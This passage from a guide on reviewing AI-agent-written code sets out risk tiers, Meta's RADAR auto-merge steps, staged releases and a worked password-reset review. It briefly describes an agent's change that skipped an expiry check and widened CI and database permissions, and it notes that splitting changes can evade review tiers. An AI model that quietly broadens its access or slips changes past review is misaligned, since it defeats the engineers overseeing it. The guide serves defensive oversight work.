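| Reach | One page or internal tool | Some customers or several modules | Any customer, or every later build |
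| Example | A spelling correction on a help page | A new way to sort past orders | Password reset, or a change to CI permissions |
| Provenance | A named owner and an accurate AI tag | Also the original request | Also a signed statement and a stored session log |
| Tests | Existing tests pass unaltered | Also new tests written from the request | Also a test for each forbidden case, and deliberate faults in the sensitive code |
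| Runtime evidence | A CI run on the exact commit | Also a recorded trial of the feature | Also a rerun on a clean machine with production settings |
| Permissions | No new access, packages or settings | An explanation for each addition | Also a trial without each new permission, to see whether the code needs it |
| Approvals | The owner, with a sample read later | One person besides the owner | Two people besides the owner, one of whom knows that code well |

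No study has tested this table as a whole, and a team should adjust it to the losses that errors would cause in its own work. For example, a hospital might put the sorting of past orders in the top tier if the orders are for drugs.

Software should assign each change's review tier based on the files and permissions it touches, because the author's description may be wrong. Authors and reviewers can raise the tier but not lower it. The list of sensitive files will have gaps, for example when an agent puts access-control code in a file called `helpers`. Pull requests for the same task should share a tier, because otherwise an author could split a dangerous change into pieces that each look harmless.

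Evidence should also suit the type of change. Respondents asked for this in a third of the usable suggestions for team rules that Rahman and colleagues collected. For example, they wanted a trial run and a rollback plan for a database change, and screenshots for a change to a page's appearance.

Sorting changes into risk tiers lets reviewers spend less time where reading does the least good. The team from the earlier queueing example receives 24 pull requests a day and spends an average of 24 minutes on each, or 576 minutes of work in a 480-minute day. Suppose ten are low tier, ten middle and four high. If reviewers spend 24 minutes on only one of the low-tier changes, 20 on each middle one and 45 on each high one, the total is 404 minutes, or 84% of the day. The queue is then stable again, even though the riskiest changes get almost twice as much review time as before.

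The daily sample checks whether low-tier changes really are low risk. If 5% of them had a fault that a careful reader would notice, a month of 20 samples would have a 64% chance of including at least one faulty change. When a sample reveals a serious fault, the team can move that kind of change up a tier.

### Companies that route changes by risk

Meta's RADAR, the system that merges low-risk changes automatically, is the most detailed published example. Routine agent-written changes there come from sets of preset instructions, such as one for removing unused code. Adams and colleagues describe how each set has to earn its place with 60 days free of production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. It also has a daily limit. Each change then passes through several steps:

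1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law and anything that needs an additional review.
2. A model trained to predict which changes will cause incidents scores the change. Sets with a strong record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, and other AI sources only if it is among the safest 20%.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. Any sign of danger, such as a way round a login, sends the change to a person.
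4. An approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges.

The risk score is useful but can miss many of the changes that cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of every 1,000 changes caused an incident, six would be among the 100 flagged and four among the other 900. A flagged change would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but the unflagged changes would still cause 40% of the incidents, which is why Meta needs the other steps.

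RADAR's low revert and incident rates, reported earlier, are partly due to its selection of safe changes. The rates also cover all 535,290 changes RADAR reviewed, not just the 331,720 it merged without human review. Meta later relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and the approval rate reached 60.31%. The paper doesn't give the earlier rate, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

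In March 2026 The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that after a series of outages Amazon had begun requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied introducing such a rule. However, a memo by a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the shopping site. According to Amazon, only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and the underlying fault was that its systems let one team's mistake spread too widely. Neither side has published results, so the episode isn't evidence that senior approval works.

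Salesforce instead tries to direct reviewers to the risky parts of a change. Its code volume rose by about 30%, while the time spent reviewing the largest pull requests levelled off or even fell. Appajodu and Boyapati, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, took this to mean that reviewers had stopped engaging with those pull requests. The company's tool groups related edits from different files and marks higher-risk areas. *Scaling Code Reviews* gives no figures for defects or review time after the tool was introduced.

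### Must a person read everything?

Some maintainers hold that a person must read every line. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to review everything a model generated before asking for anyone else's time. The best argument for this is that someone must judge whether a change is worth having in the system as a whole, which tests can't settle. Lamb still sees a lot of generated code that works but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. He knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. Kling adds that whoever introduces code must be able to answer for its consequences.

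One argument for letting agents merge code without human review is that reviewers miss many faults even when they look for them, and time spent reviewing a spelling correction can't be spent reviewing a change to password resets. Meta's experience suggests that some changes can be merged unreviewed at very large scale. According to a footnote, domain experts examined all the incidents and deemed none to "have been detected by a human reviewer", which apparently means that human review would not have prevented them.

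Each argument is strongest for a different kind of change. Meta's automatic merges are mostly routine work from sources with a clean record, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could safely merge a new feature. Lamb's objection has little force when the change removes unused code, because nobody disputes the purpose. It applies fully to a new feature, but it only requires that someone who understands the system ask whether the change makes sense. That person may not need to read every line of generated test data to decide.

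A sensible rule is therefore to let low-tier changes merge automatically once their source has a record, and to have a person judge everything else. In the top tier, someone should read every line that controls access, money or deletion. AI reviewers can comment in any tier, but they accept too many faulty patches to replace any of the required human reviewers.

Automatic merging can also gradually reduce how well a team knows its system. Reviews are one of the ways colleagues learn how a system works, and Adams and colleagues warn that they may learn less this way as automation covers more changes. A team that reads only a sample of changes should rotate who reads it.

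### Releasing the change in stages

A merge puts code into the official copy, but customers need not all get it at once. Meta follows tests and review with a canary release, in which a small share of servers or users gets the new version first. Engineers watch the logs and other measurements, then widen the release or roll it back. Before merging a major change, Apache DataFusion leaves it open for at least 24 hours after approval so that people in other time zones can object.

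A staged release limits harm more reliably than it finds faults. Suppose customers request 500 password resets a day, and one in every 1,000 requests triggers a fault. If 10% of customers get the new version, they will make about 50 requests a day, so the chance of seeing the fault on the first day is about 5%. But if the fault does occur, it cannot affect the other 90% of customers. Staged releases are meant to contain the kind of damage seen in Amazon's outage, in which, by the company's own account, one team's mistake spread too far.

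What the team measures matters as much as how slowly it goes. The missing expiry check would never show up as an error, because the faulty program reports success when it accepts an old link. A better measurement is the number of completed resets whose link was more than 15 minutes old. That number should be zero, and a single case should alert the owner. The team would still discover the fault only after somebody used an old link, but that is far better than learning of it from a customer's complaint months later.

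Reverting the code would not restore a password that an intruder had changed, and old links stored in the database would work again if the team later redeployed the faulty version. The team should therefore have a switch that turns off password reset without a new release and a command that cancels all outstanding links, and should rehearse using both before the first customer gets the feature.

The owner's job continues after the merge. During the release, the owner watches the measurements and has the authority to turn the feature off without waiting for a meeting. Later, the owner investigates reports, repairs faults and keeps the README accurate. RADAR automatically reviews a person's change only if that person belongs to an on-call rotation, a schedule of who responds to failures. An agent can monitor the measurements and even turn the feature off, but a customer who has lost an account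 needs a person who can explain what happened. An owner who changes jobs has to hand the feature to a named person.

### The decision on the password reset

The password reset falls in the high tier on all three questions. A fault could let a stranger take control of an account, the exposure of anything the stranger reads there can't be undone, and any customer could be affected because they all have passwords. The edit to the CI permissions would put the change in the high tier on its own.

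The earlier checks showed that the code never enforces the expiry time and that none of the 40 tests depends on the real link checker. They also showed that the build job has write permission it doesn't need, and that the reset code's database login lets it read payment records, which it doesn't need to do.

The reviewer returns the pull request with six conditions and the evidence that would meet each one.

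| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Refuse links more than 15 minutes old | Tests at 14 and 16 minutes, and a new rerun by the reviewer |
| Test the real link checker | At least one test fails when the checker accepts every link |
| Decide whether a link can work twice, and whether it works at exactly 15 minutes | The decisions in the ticket, with a test for each |
| Restore `contents: read` in the CI settings | All tests pass without write access |
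| Give the reset code a database login limited to accounts and reset links | A reset succeeds, and an attempt to read the payments table fails |
| Explain how the code rejects a late link | The developer points to the line and traces the 10:16 case without the agent's help |

The third condition needs a decision from whoever is responsible for the product, since neither the developer nor the agent should settle it by writing a test.

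Returning the change is better than closing it because the company still wants the feature, much of the code works, and the developer now knows what is missing. The agent could probably make most of the repairs within an hour. The team will then repeat the tests and the rerun on the new commit before two people other than the developer approve it.
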